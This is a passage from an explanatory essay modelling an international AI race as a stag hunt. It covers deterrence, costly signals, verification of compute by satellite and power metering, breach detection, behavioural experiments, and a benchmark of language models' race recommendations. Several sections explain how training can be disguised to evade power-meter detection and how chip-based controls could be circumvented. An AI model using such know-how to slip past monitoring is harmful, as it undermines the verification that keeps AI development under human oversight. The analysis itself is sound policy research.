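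Hendrycks and Khoja also think a government cannot base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about what they are building. The strength of this point depends on how bad being trampled would be. If it were a hundred times as bad as war instead of ten, the rival would tolerate only a 1 percent chance of it. With the same doubts about whether the advantage is possible and who would get it, the rival would need to be about 97 percent confident of American intentions.

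The alternative, threatening to attack a rival's AI projects, also has a credibility problem. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. If he is right, the leading state has less reason to fear an attack and so less reason to make costly promises, while its rival still has reason to race.

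### Whether decisive power is attainable

A rival with nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike can itself punish trampling. Tan shows this with a simple formula. Let π be the chance of destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them, and D the harm from retaliation. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (1 − π)D/π. If retaliation would do 1,000 points of harm and the prize is 45, the attacker must be about 96 percent sure of success. By contrast, Tan thinks the first state to get AGI would no longer face a credible threat of retaliation.

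Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours in 2026, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. To defeat it, a state would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or stop the missiles in flight. Submarines are the hardest targets because they move quietly through a vast, noisy ocean. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. Rivals could respond with decoys and jamming. According to a summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, even a strike that destroyed 95 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal would leave enough weapons to do unacceptable damage.

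James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He expects the nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to one another after AGI, though he thinks AGI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people.

Pimpale argues that the cost of countering nuclear arsenals, rather than physics, has protected them, and that AI could lower that cost by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up with an attacker who builds more missiles. If AI-assisted engineering cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender can outbuild the attacker. Cheap satellites and underwater drones might also make it possible to track submarines.

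Countermeasures take time, so fast progress would favour the leader. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class submarine, which began construction in 2020 and is due for completion in 2031. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the calculation.

According to the interview summary, the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, partly for ethical and political reasons. This is some evidence that a state with a great advantage can hold back. But the monopoly was temporary, and a rival can infer little from that restraint about how future leaders would act.

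Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that fear of a decisive advantage would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. But Rendall et al. think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Governments might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

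The doubts that make reassurance easier could therefore disappear just when a rival most needs reassurance. Pimpale adds that states may expand their arsenals and allow less time for decisions as soon as they believe a decisive advantage is coming, even if they are wrong. A government that wants to make binding promises has reason to make them early, while its rival is still unsure and its own future leaders do not yet know how much they would be giving up.

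### Reading the signals

An earlier report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, *Decoding Intentions* (2023), took a broader view of what AI signals might reveal. Published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it applied the same four kinds of cost to AI. Publicly committing to test AI models is a way of tying hands, and building test facilities is a sunk cost. Keeping track of the chips in data centres is an instalment cost. Investing in AI models whose workings people can understand is a reducible cost, because it can pay for itself later.

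By Patell and Guest's reasoning, spending money on a test facility cannot prove that a state would not dominate its rivals. The spending may still be informative about safety, because publishing test results costs less for a developer that already tests its models carefully than for a careless one, which must first run the tests. Chip accounting is useful mainly because of what it lets a rival see, and much less because of what it costs.

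Imbrie and colleagues warn that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A government and its companies can make each other's commitments more credible if their messages agree. But the openness that makes a signal convincing can conflict with privacy and security.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, goes further and counts anything observable about a developer as a possible signal, including what it chooses not to say. A signal's meaning depends on how well it matches the behaviour of those who send it, so a company's ethical principles are informative only if companies that publish them behave better. If careless companies can win customers by publishing principles, they will do so too, and the principles will no longer be informative. Signals that take more resources to send are harder to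 fake, but a company that sends them may fall behind its competitors.

Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026 illustrates how hard signals of restraint are to read. In April, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page document on the model, which it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences. Customers and regulators might take the decision to give up revenue by withholding a product as a sign of caution. A foreign government might instead notice that American organisations now had a powerful tool that its own did not. Patell and Guest point out that Chinese military researchers have treated American companies' AI as an extension of the American state.

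Anthropic also amended a core safety principle that year as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Whether or not her criticism is fair, a commitment that a company can revise under competitive pressure gives outsiders little assurance about how the company will act under greater pressure.

Government commitments have weakened too. The United States has not withdrawn its Biden-era declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the Irregular Warfare Center reports that it seems to receive little attention. Several nuclear powers have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means or how to hold one another to it. A government that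 breaks such a promise can deny having done so, which makes it hard to impose the penalty that would make the promise credible.

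## Does seeing a rival's preparations make restraint safer?

A state can also learn about a rival by watching its preparations. In a stag hunt, good enough observation can remove the bad equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) splits each action into preparation and execution. Hunters pack gear for deer or for rabbits, look over each other's equipment from a distance, and then decide whether to go ahead. A hunter who sees the wrong gear can make enough noise to scare off all the game, forcing everyone to start again.

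For two states, the steps are:

1. Each state prepares either to restrain or to race, without knowing what the other is preparing.
2. Each gets a sighting of the other's preparations, which is correct with some fixed probability above one half.
3. Each decides whether to go ahead or revise. If both go ahead, their plans take effect. If either revises, both return to the first step.

Each return to the first step multiplies the eventual payoffs by a discount factor, δ, so with a δ of 0.95 each delay reduces them by 5 percent. States that never go ahead get 0. Payoffs in the model must be positive, so the running example is used here with 1 added to each number, which gives R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. Racing is still risk-dominant.

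Observing a rival's preparations, however accurately, is not enough to eliminate the equilibrium in which both states race. A state that is certain its rival will prepare to race will dismiss any sign of restraint as an observation error.

Occasional mistakes change this. Suppose the rival normally races, but 5 percent of the time it prepares to restrain by mistake and goes through with it. A state that always races gets 3 in most cases and 5 when the rival slips, an average of 3.10. It could instead prepare to restrain every time and go ahead only when it sees the rival doing the same. If its sightings are almost perfect, it waits about 20 rounds on average and then gets 6. Allowing for the delays, this plan is worth

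(0.05 × 6) / (1 − 0.95δ),

which is more than 3.10 when δ is above about 0.95. Each delay may therefore cost at most about 5 percent of the payoff. If it costs 1 percent, waiting is worth 5.04.

In the learning models, mistakes favoured racing because a state that restrained by mistake usually did so alone. A state that sees its rival's preparations can wait until the rival restrains by mistake, and only then restrain itself. If sightings are near-perfect, it almost never restrains alone, so the loss from doing so, which made racing risk-dominant, hardly matters. Mutual restraint is also robust to states racing by mistake, if this happens less than 20 percent of the time.

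Kuhle proves that if both states make such mistakes, the probability of ending in mutual restraint approaches one in every equilibrium as sightings become perfect and the loss from a delay shrinks to zero. With these payoffs, the probability rises slowly. If sightings are 99.9 percent accurate and the loss from a delay is 0.1 percent, his formula guarantees mutual restraint at least 77 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy and a 1 percent loss, the formula doesn't guarantee any minimum probability of mutual restraint.

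Accuracy matters so much because real restraint is rare. If sightings are 95 percent accurate and the rival restrains 5 percent of the time, false sightings of restraint are as common as true ones, so a sighting of restraint is right only half the time. Waiting for one is then worthwhile only if the loss from each delay is less than about 1.4 percent. Below about 93 percent accuracy, waiting is not worthwhile even if delays cause no loss.

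### Whether a state can stop its rival

Kuhle's result also depends on a veto. Plans take effect only if both players agree, so a state that has prepared to restrain can refuse to go ahead when it sees its rival preparing to race. If either player can force execution without penalty, all the original equilibria return, however accurately the players observe each other's preparations. A racing rival then forces execution, and the state that was waiting for a better moment gets a payoff of 1.

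The result holds again if forcing execution reduces a player's payoff by more than 5, the value of racing alone. When the reduction is small but not zero, observation can even help the aggressor. In Kuhle's example, where the reduction is 0.01, both players prepare to race, and each forces execution whenever it sees the other preparing to restrain, to exploit the other before it can withdraw. Kuhle leaves open what happens at most values in between.

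An AI race looks more like the version with forcing, because a state can train a model even if its rival refuses to go ahead. In Kuhle's model, delay reduces both players' payoffs by the same proportion and gives neither an advantage, but in an AI race, a state that spends the delay building data centres is further ahead when it ends.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms could escape a race without a veto because they could stop visibly and permanently. Kuhle's players can always change their plans, so neither can lead the other by example. Neither argument is much help to a state that can't commit itself to restraint or block its rival.

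Sabotage is one possible veto, though Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could destroy enough of the other's AI infrastructure. Special chips are another, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests configuring them to require several states' approval for large new training runs. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider chips whose operating rules expire unless every approving state signs an update. Any of those states could then halt development everywhere by refusing to sign.

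They warn that a state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could withhold its signature and shut down everyone else's chips. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the system gradually by making some without the controls. In Kuhle's terms, the cost of forcing is the cost of assembling enough computing power outside the system. That cost is high while a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them, but nobody has shown that it exceeds the value of racing alone.

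### When information makes a race more dangerous

Kuhle's players observe each other's plans, but in models where states observe each other's capabilities, information can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that gives every team a payoff of 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

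The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. With two teams, the model gives:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High enmity (e = 1), μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Lower enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. A weak team can win only if its rival is weak too, so the danger is limited when weak teams are rare. When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. Two highly capable teams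 will therefore be reckless if their capabilities are equal.

Complete ignorance is the safest case, but no government can choose it, because it includes not knowing one's own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, since developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

They also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, a state whose score is higher by k has odds of e^(mk) to 1 of winning, where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20.

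A larger role for luck can reverse the result. In the main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that even closely matched states gain little by cutting corners. Public knowledge then reduces the danger overall, because states with very different capabilities can see the gap and compete less.

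Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private knowledge** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Public knowledge** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information could have prevented much of that build-up. By contrast, after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States gave its delayed satellite programme a higher priority and launched a satellite within four months.

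These cases are illustrations chosen to fit the model, and they involve different kinds of danger. The missile race produced more weapons, which is not the same as careless engineering. South Africa's secrecy also avoided a reaction from other states, but it is hard to know whether any would have raced had they known more.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that the value of openness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Scientists in several countries were still publishing important results, and it was unclear how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long it would take to build a bomb, and it was spending far more. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is safer early on, when progress is uncertain, and riskier near the end. This complicates arms control,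 because governments are likely to want information about a rival most when the race seems close to finishing.

A false belief that the race is close can be dangerous too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to think they had rushed because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress, and that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese progress in AI. Better intelligence reduces the danger if it shows that the rival is well behind, but these models predict that it increases the danger if it shows that the rival is almost level.

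### Capability, safety effort and intention

A state watching its rival might learn about its capability, its safety effort or its intention. Learning about capability does not directly show whether the rival will restrain itself, which is what matters in a stag hunt. In the races modelled by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the teams cannot agree to stop, and each level of knowledge leads to one equilibrium. Information changes how dangerous that equilibrium is. In Kuhle's model, information changes which equilibrium the players reach, so the results are compatible.

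Evidence of a rival's safety effort can encourage restraint or undermine it. In a decisive race between equals, a team that sees its rival working at a safety level of 0.5 can win by choosing a level just below that. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach their equilibrium by each cutting safety slightly in response to the others. But if the states can also detect and respond to a breach, seeing the other's caution gives each a reason to remain cautious, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that keep pace with safety research.

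Restraint requires confidence that the rival will also show restraint, and evidence of its intentions raises that confidence. A hunter's equipment shows what he intends to catch, because a rabbit net is useless for catching deer. AI equipment is less informative because the same chips can train a more powerful model or run an existing one for customers. A new data centre might therefore look the same whether its owner planned to race or show restraint. It is good evidence of capability, and seeing such evidence could worsen a close race. What the owner uses the chips for is better evidence of intention.

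### What states can detect now

Satellites are good at finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. This limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

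Finding all the chips is much harder. The research group Epoch AI has located large data centres holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity use might not reveal such a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as a problem for inspectors.

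At a known site, a power meter may be enough to tell whether the chips are training an AI model. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the method detects at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate.

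An operator can disguise training by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The best disguise found evades detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but the meter still detects at least 87 percent of such runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed 93 to 267 percent more computing power to reach the same result. The detection method has not been tested in a real data centre, and other work with a regular rhythm can trigger false alarms.

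These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a meter could increase trust. If a racing state had to train on a monitored site and used the best disguise, a day with no training detected would be at least 7.7 times as likely under restraint as under racing. In the running example, a government that initially saw only a 21 percent chance that its rival was restraining itself would then reach the two-thirds it needs. But if a racing state had an even chance of being able to train at a hidden site, the government would have to start at about 53 percent. The value of a good meter therefore depends heavily on how many chips are outside the monitored sites.

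Rare restraint is a problem here too. If a rival restrains only 5 percent of the time, as in the example with mistakes, a quiet day on the meter raises the estimated chance of restraint to just 29 percent. That is too low to make Kuhle's waiting strategy worthwhile, even if there are no hidden sites and delaying does no harm. Metering can reassure governments that already have some trust in each other, but at this accuracy it could not end mutual racing in the way his model describes.

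Research is harder to observe than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He calls computing on that scale "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier still need larger tests, which are easier to detect.

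Scher lists 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying limits on research. Several rely on people, who may know what a government intends even when inspectors can't tell from its buildings. He suggests rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, and interviews with researchers. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to monitor. Monitoring them will help less as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems are easy to copy and hard to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections that countries have no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

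Secrecy about capability has its own dangers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without reporting rules, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before its own government knew the model existed. It also points out that tests of AI often miss important abilities. Even a government that wanted to disclose exactly how capable its systems were might therefore be unable to do so.

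### How quickly a breach has to come to light

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a breach is detected. A state may be unable to stop the breach, but it can reduce its value by responding early. Aarne and Petrie estimate how early. They value continued cooperation at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0, and they assume that any race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the first state to break an agreement wins the race with probability w, breaking it is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × w, which is less than 1 when w is below 0.74. If the other side notices and responds at once, w should be close to one half, so they think an agreement could be stable.

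If both states have even odds when both race from the start, the same numbers also give the confidence that restraint requires:

| First defector's chance of winning (w) | Required confidence |
|---|---|
| 55% | 21% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 83% |
| Above 74% | None is enough |

Restraint is risk-dominant only when w is below about 62 percent. Between 62 and 74 percent, the agreement is stable but racing is risk-dominant. Detecting breaches sooner can therefore greatly strengthen an agreement that already looks stable.

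If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation instead of 1.5 times, the agreement is stable only when w is below 56 percent. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to a third brings the limit back to about 75 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI, which would make cheating more tempting than it is in these calculations.

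Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only verify what chips are doing with agreements in which the chips themselves enforce the rules. Under enforcement, a state that found a way round the rules could race while its rivals' chips still held them back, which would raise w. Under verification alone, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable in most cases. If it collapsed, however, a very fast race could follow, because every state would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips. They would favour enforcement if a few hours of unrestricted development could bring a decisive advantage, because rivals could not then respond in time.

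## What do people and AI models do when they play these games?

Every prediction so far rests on an assumption about how players reason, learn or read signals. Experimenters can test these assumptions by setting the payoffs and paying people according to what they and their partners choose. Most of these games have neutral labels and no story about arms or AI, so "restrain" here means the action that gives the better equilibrium if both players choose it, and "race" means the safer alternative.

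### Choosing without talking

Large groups coordinate badly. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose whole numbers from 1 to 7. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Within a few rounds the lowest number in every large group was 1, and by the tenth round nearly three-quarters of the players were choosing it. When the same two people played together throughout, most pairs reached 7.

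The payoffs account for much of this difference. Choosing 7 instead of 1 earns a player 60 cents more if everyone else chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anyone chooses 1. A player therefore needs to be 50 percent confident that all the others will choose 7. With 14 others who decide independently, that means being about 95 percent confident in each of them. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) also attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do, and explains it by how players adapt from round to round.

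Large groups can coordinate better if they start small. Experimenters have built large groups that coordinate well by starting with a few players and gradually adding newcomers who had seen the group's record. When newcomers had not seen the record, coordination failed. An AI agreement that began with two or three states might grow the same way if later members could check how the first had behaved.

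*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) provides the broadest evidence on two-player games. It first combines eight earlier experiments, in which 970 people played stag hunts with changing partners and no communication. Restraint was more common when players needed less confidence that their partner would also restrain. But among games in which racing was risk-dominant, the share of players who restrained in the eighth round ranged from none to 90 percent. Some of this variation seems to arise because players restrained more when they could expect to meet the same partner more often.

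Dal Bó and colleagues then ran an experiment of their own, in which people played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Mutual restraint was always worth 90 points and mutual racing 60, while T and S varied. The table shows six of the games, as played by the 70 people in the main version:

| T | S | Required confidence | Restrained in round 1 | Restrained in round 15 |
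|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

The third game requires the same confidence as the running example. Nearly half the players restrained at first, but only a tenth did at the end, which is roughly what the learning models predict. The results of the second and fourth games fit those models less well. Restraint was risk-dominant only in the fourth, yet more people restrained in the second, where a player who restrained against a racing partner lost just 20 points. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to restrain.

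Early chance events may also matter. In a game with a required confidence of 43 percent, restraint rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another.

People also restrained much more often when they played only one game per round. In a game with a required confidence of 62 percent, only 20 percent of people restrained in the last round when it was one of 16 games on the screen. When it was the only game, restraint grew with experience and reached high levels. People who played a single, more complicated game with five actions behaved much like those who played a single simple one, which counts against Dal Bó and colleagues' suspicion that 16 games were too much to think about.

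Attitudes to risk explain little of this. In one version, points raised a player's chance of winning $35 instead of converting directly into money, which in theory makes players indifferent to risk. By the last round, they behaved about the same as players in the main version. This experiment therefore doesn't support Mohammadi and colleagues' model, in which caution favours racing.

Two games that require the same confidence can also differ in how many points a player loses by choosing wrongly. In 2001, Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three stag hunts with a required confidence of 80 percent. In all three, R was 45 and S was 0, but T and P were 35 and 40 in the first, 40 and 20 in the second, and 42 and 12 in the third. A player who was 90 percent sure that a partner would restrain would gain 5 points by restraining too in the first game, 2.5 in the second and 1.5 in the third.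 The 192 players were split into groups of eight and played 75 rounds against others in their group. Players with a larger incentive responded more strongly to what they had seen and were more likely to end up racing.

*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* disputes the explanation. Racing was almost free of risk in the first of the three games, where it paid either 35 or 40, but in the third it paid from 12 to 42. Racing was therefore also safer when the incentive was larger. When the experimenters held the relative riskiness of the two actions constant, a larger incentive had no effect on people's choices, but changing the riskiness without changing the incentive shifted choices sharply.

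### Messages and payments

Communication can help players avoid a race. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, 1992) tested this with a stag hunt that had a required confidence of 80 percent. Without messages, almost everyone raced. About half the pairs reached mutual restraint in the later rounds when one player could first announce an intended action, and about nine in ten did when both could. Two-way messages may have worked so much better because a player who sends a promise and hears nothing back still has to guess whether the other believed it.

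In that game T equals P, so a player who plans to race gains nothing by deceiving the other. This makes it an easy case for communication. Clark, Kay and Sefton repeated it and also ran a version in which T was larger than P, where Aumann's objection applies. Messages helped much less in the second version, as Aumann would expect. But the change in T may not explain the whole difference, because the second version also required more confidence that the other player would hold back, 87.5 percent instead of 80.

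Charness also used payoffs to which Aumann's objection applied, but let only one player send a message. Most pairs still reached the better outcome. But messages worked much less well when the sender had to choose an action before writing the message. This fits the reply that a promise can shape the sender's own plan, which it cannot do once the sender has chosen.

One-way messages succeeded in Charness's experiment, while two-way messages often failed in Clark and colleagues', so the number of messages does not explain why talk helped more in one than in the other. The running example has T larger than P, so it is one of the harder cases. Two governments in that position could reasonably hope that a promise would help, but could not count on it.

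Direct tests of burning money in a two-player stag hunt are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from larger groups. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to take part in a coordination game with several ranked equilibria. Players who paid a high price then reached the best equilibrium, as forward induction predicts.

In 1996, Cachon and Camerer found a simpler explanation in *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*. Players seemed to expect one another to avoid any choice that was certain to lose them money. Coordination improved even when everyone had to pay a fee to play, and forward induction cannot explain this because players learn nothing about one another's plans from a compulsory fee. If they are right, a government's sacrifice might work only when its rival thinks the government must earn it back, and the rival could easily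 see it as money already gone.

### An AI race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a game closer to the models of AI races. Pairs of people recruited online played rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development, then saw what the other had chosen and how far each had got. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each round also paid both players 1 unit if both were safe and 2 units if both were unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

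The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a player who was unsafe half the time under a maximum of 60 percent faced a 30 percent risk.

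Suppose first that each player is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. Over nine rounds, two safe players get 50 + 9 = 59 each. If p is the maximum risk, two unsafe players expect 68(1 − p) each. An unsafe player facing a safe one expects 121.6(1 − p), and the safe one gets 5.4. Mutual safety is an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which requires p to be at least about 0.515. Mutual unsafety is an equilibrium when 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which requires p to be at most about 0.921. Between those values both are equilibria, and the game is a stag hunt.

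Safety becomes risk-dominant when 59 − 121.6(1 − p) exceeds 68(1 − p) − 5.4, which happens above a maximum risk of about 0.66. The 60 and 90 percent versions lie on opposite sides of that line:

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Required confidence | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | None is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 56% |
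| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56% |

The required confidence falls from 68 percent to 3 percent between the last two rows, yet players were unsafe equally often. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the higher risk would make people act more safely. They also predicted that attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often people were unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. With samples of 105 and 136 people, they could have missed a small effect of the maximum risk but probably not a large one.

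This result does not clearly show that risk dominance failed, because players could switch actions during the race. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can play unsafe once, then safe for the rest of the race, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player faces a 10 percent chance of a setback and expects about 99 units instead of 59. When players can do this, playing safe throughout is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

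Fernández Domingos and Han therefore analysed a game with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, the only equilibria involve players who start unsafe. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy, so two such players stay safe throughout. When players strongly favour successful strategies in choosing whom to imitate, this version predicts almost universal unsafe play at 60 percent and almost none at 90. Conditional play thus explains why the simple stag hunt describes the game poorly, but not why the results at 60 and 90 percent were so similar. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players often behave randomly and that payoffs only weakly affect their choices.

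The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after noticing that players were not behaving as expected. Players were unsafe more often in this version, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages. But 69 percent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and that treat the two members of a pair as connected.

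Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that players were more likely to be unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe. In one of their main regressions, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, as would be expected if unsafe behaviour spreads through retaliation or fear. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being generally more unsafe than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent response may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

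The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just made safe choices, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one regression and not significant in another that left out the player's first move. If the player had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that a lead instead made another unsafe choice somewhat more likely. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to be unsafe later, though this was only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

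These patterns came from a search after the main predictions had failed, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on everything both players did before, so the regressions cannot isolate the effect of a single move. In addition, a player's recklessness could harm only that player, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model shared harm turns the race into a stag hunt.

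### What language models recommend

Governments may come to rely on AI systems for advice in a crisis, so it matters what those systems recommend. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 short stories about risks from AI, each built around a simple game. The game was a stag hunt in 317 of the stories. Each model read the story from each side separately and recommended an action without knowing what it had recommended to the other side.

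On average, the two recommendations produced mutual restraint in 57 percent of the stag hunts. They produced mutual racing in about 19 percent, and in most of the rest one side restrained while the other raced. A model could therefore fail to coordinate even with itself. The differences between models were large:

| Model | Mutual restraint in stag hunts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% |
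| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% |

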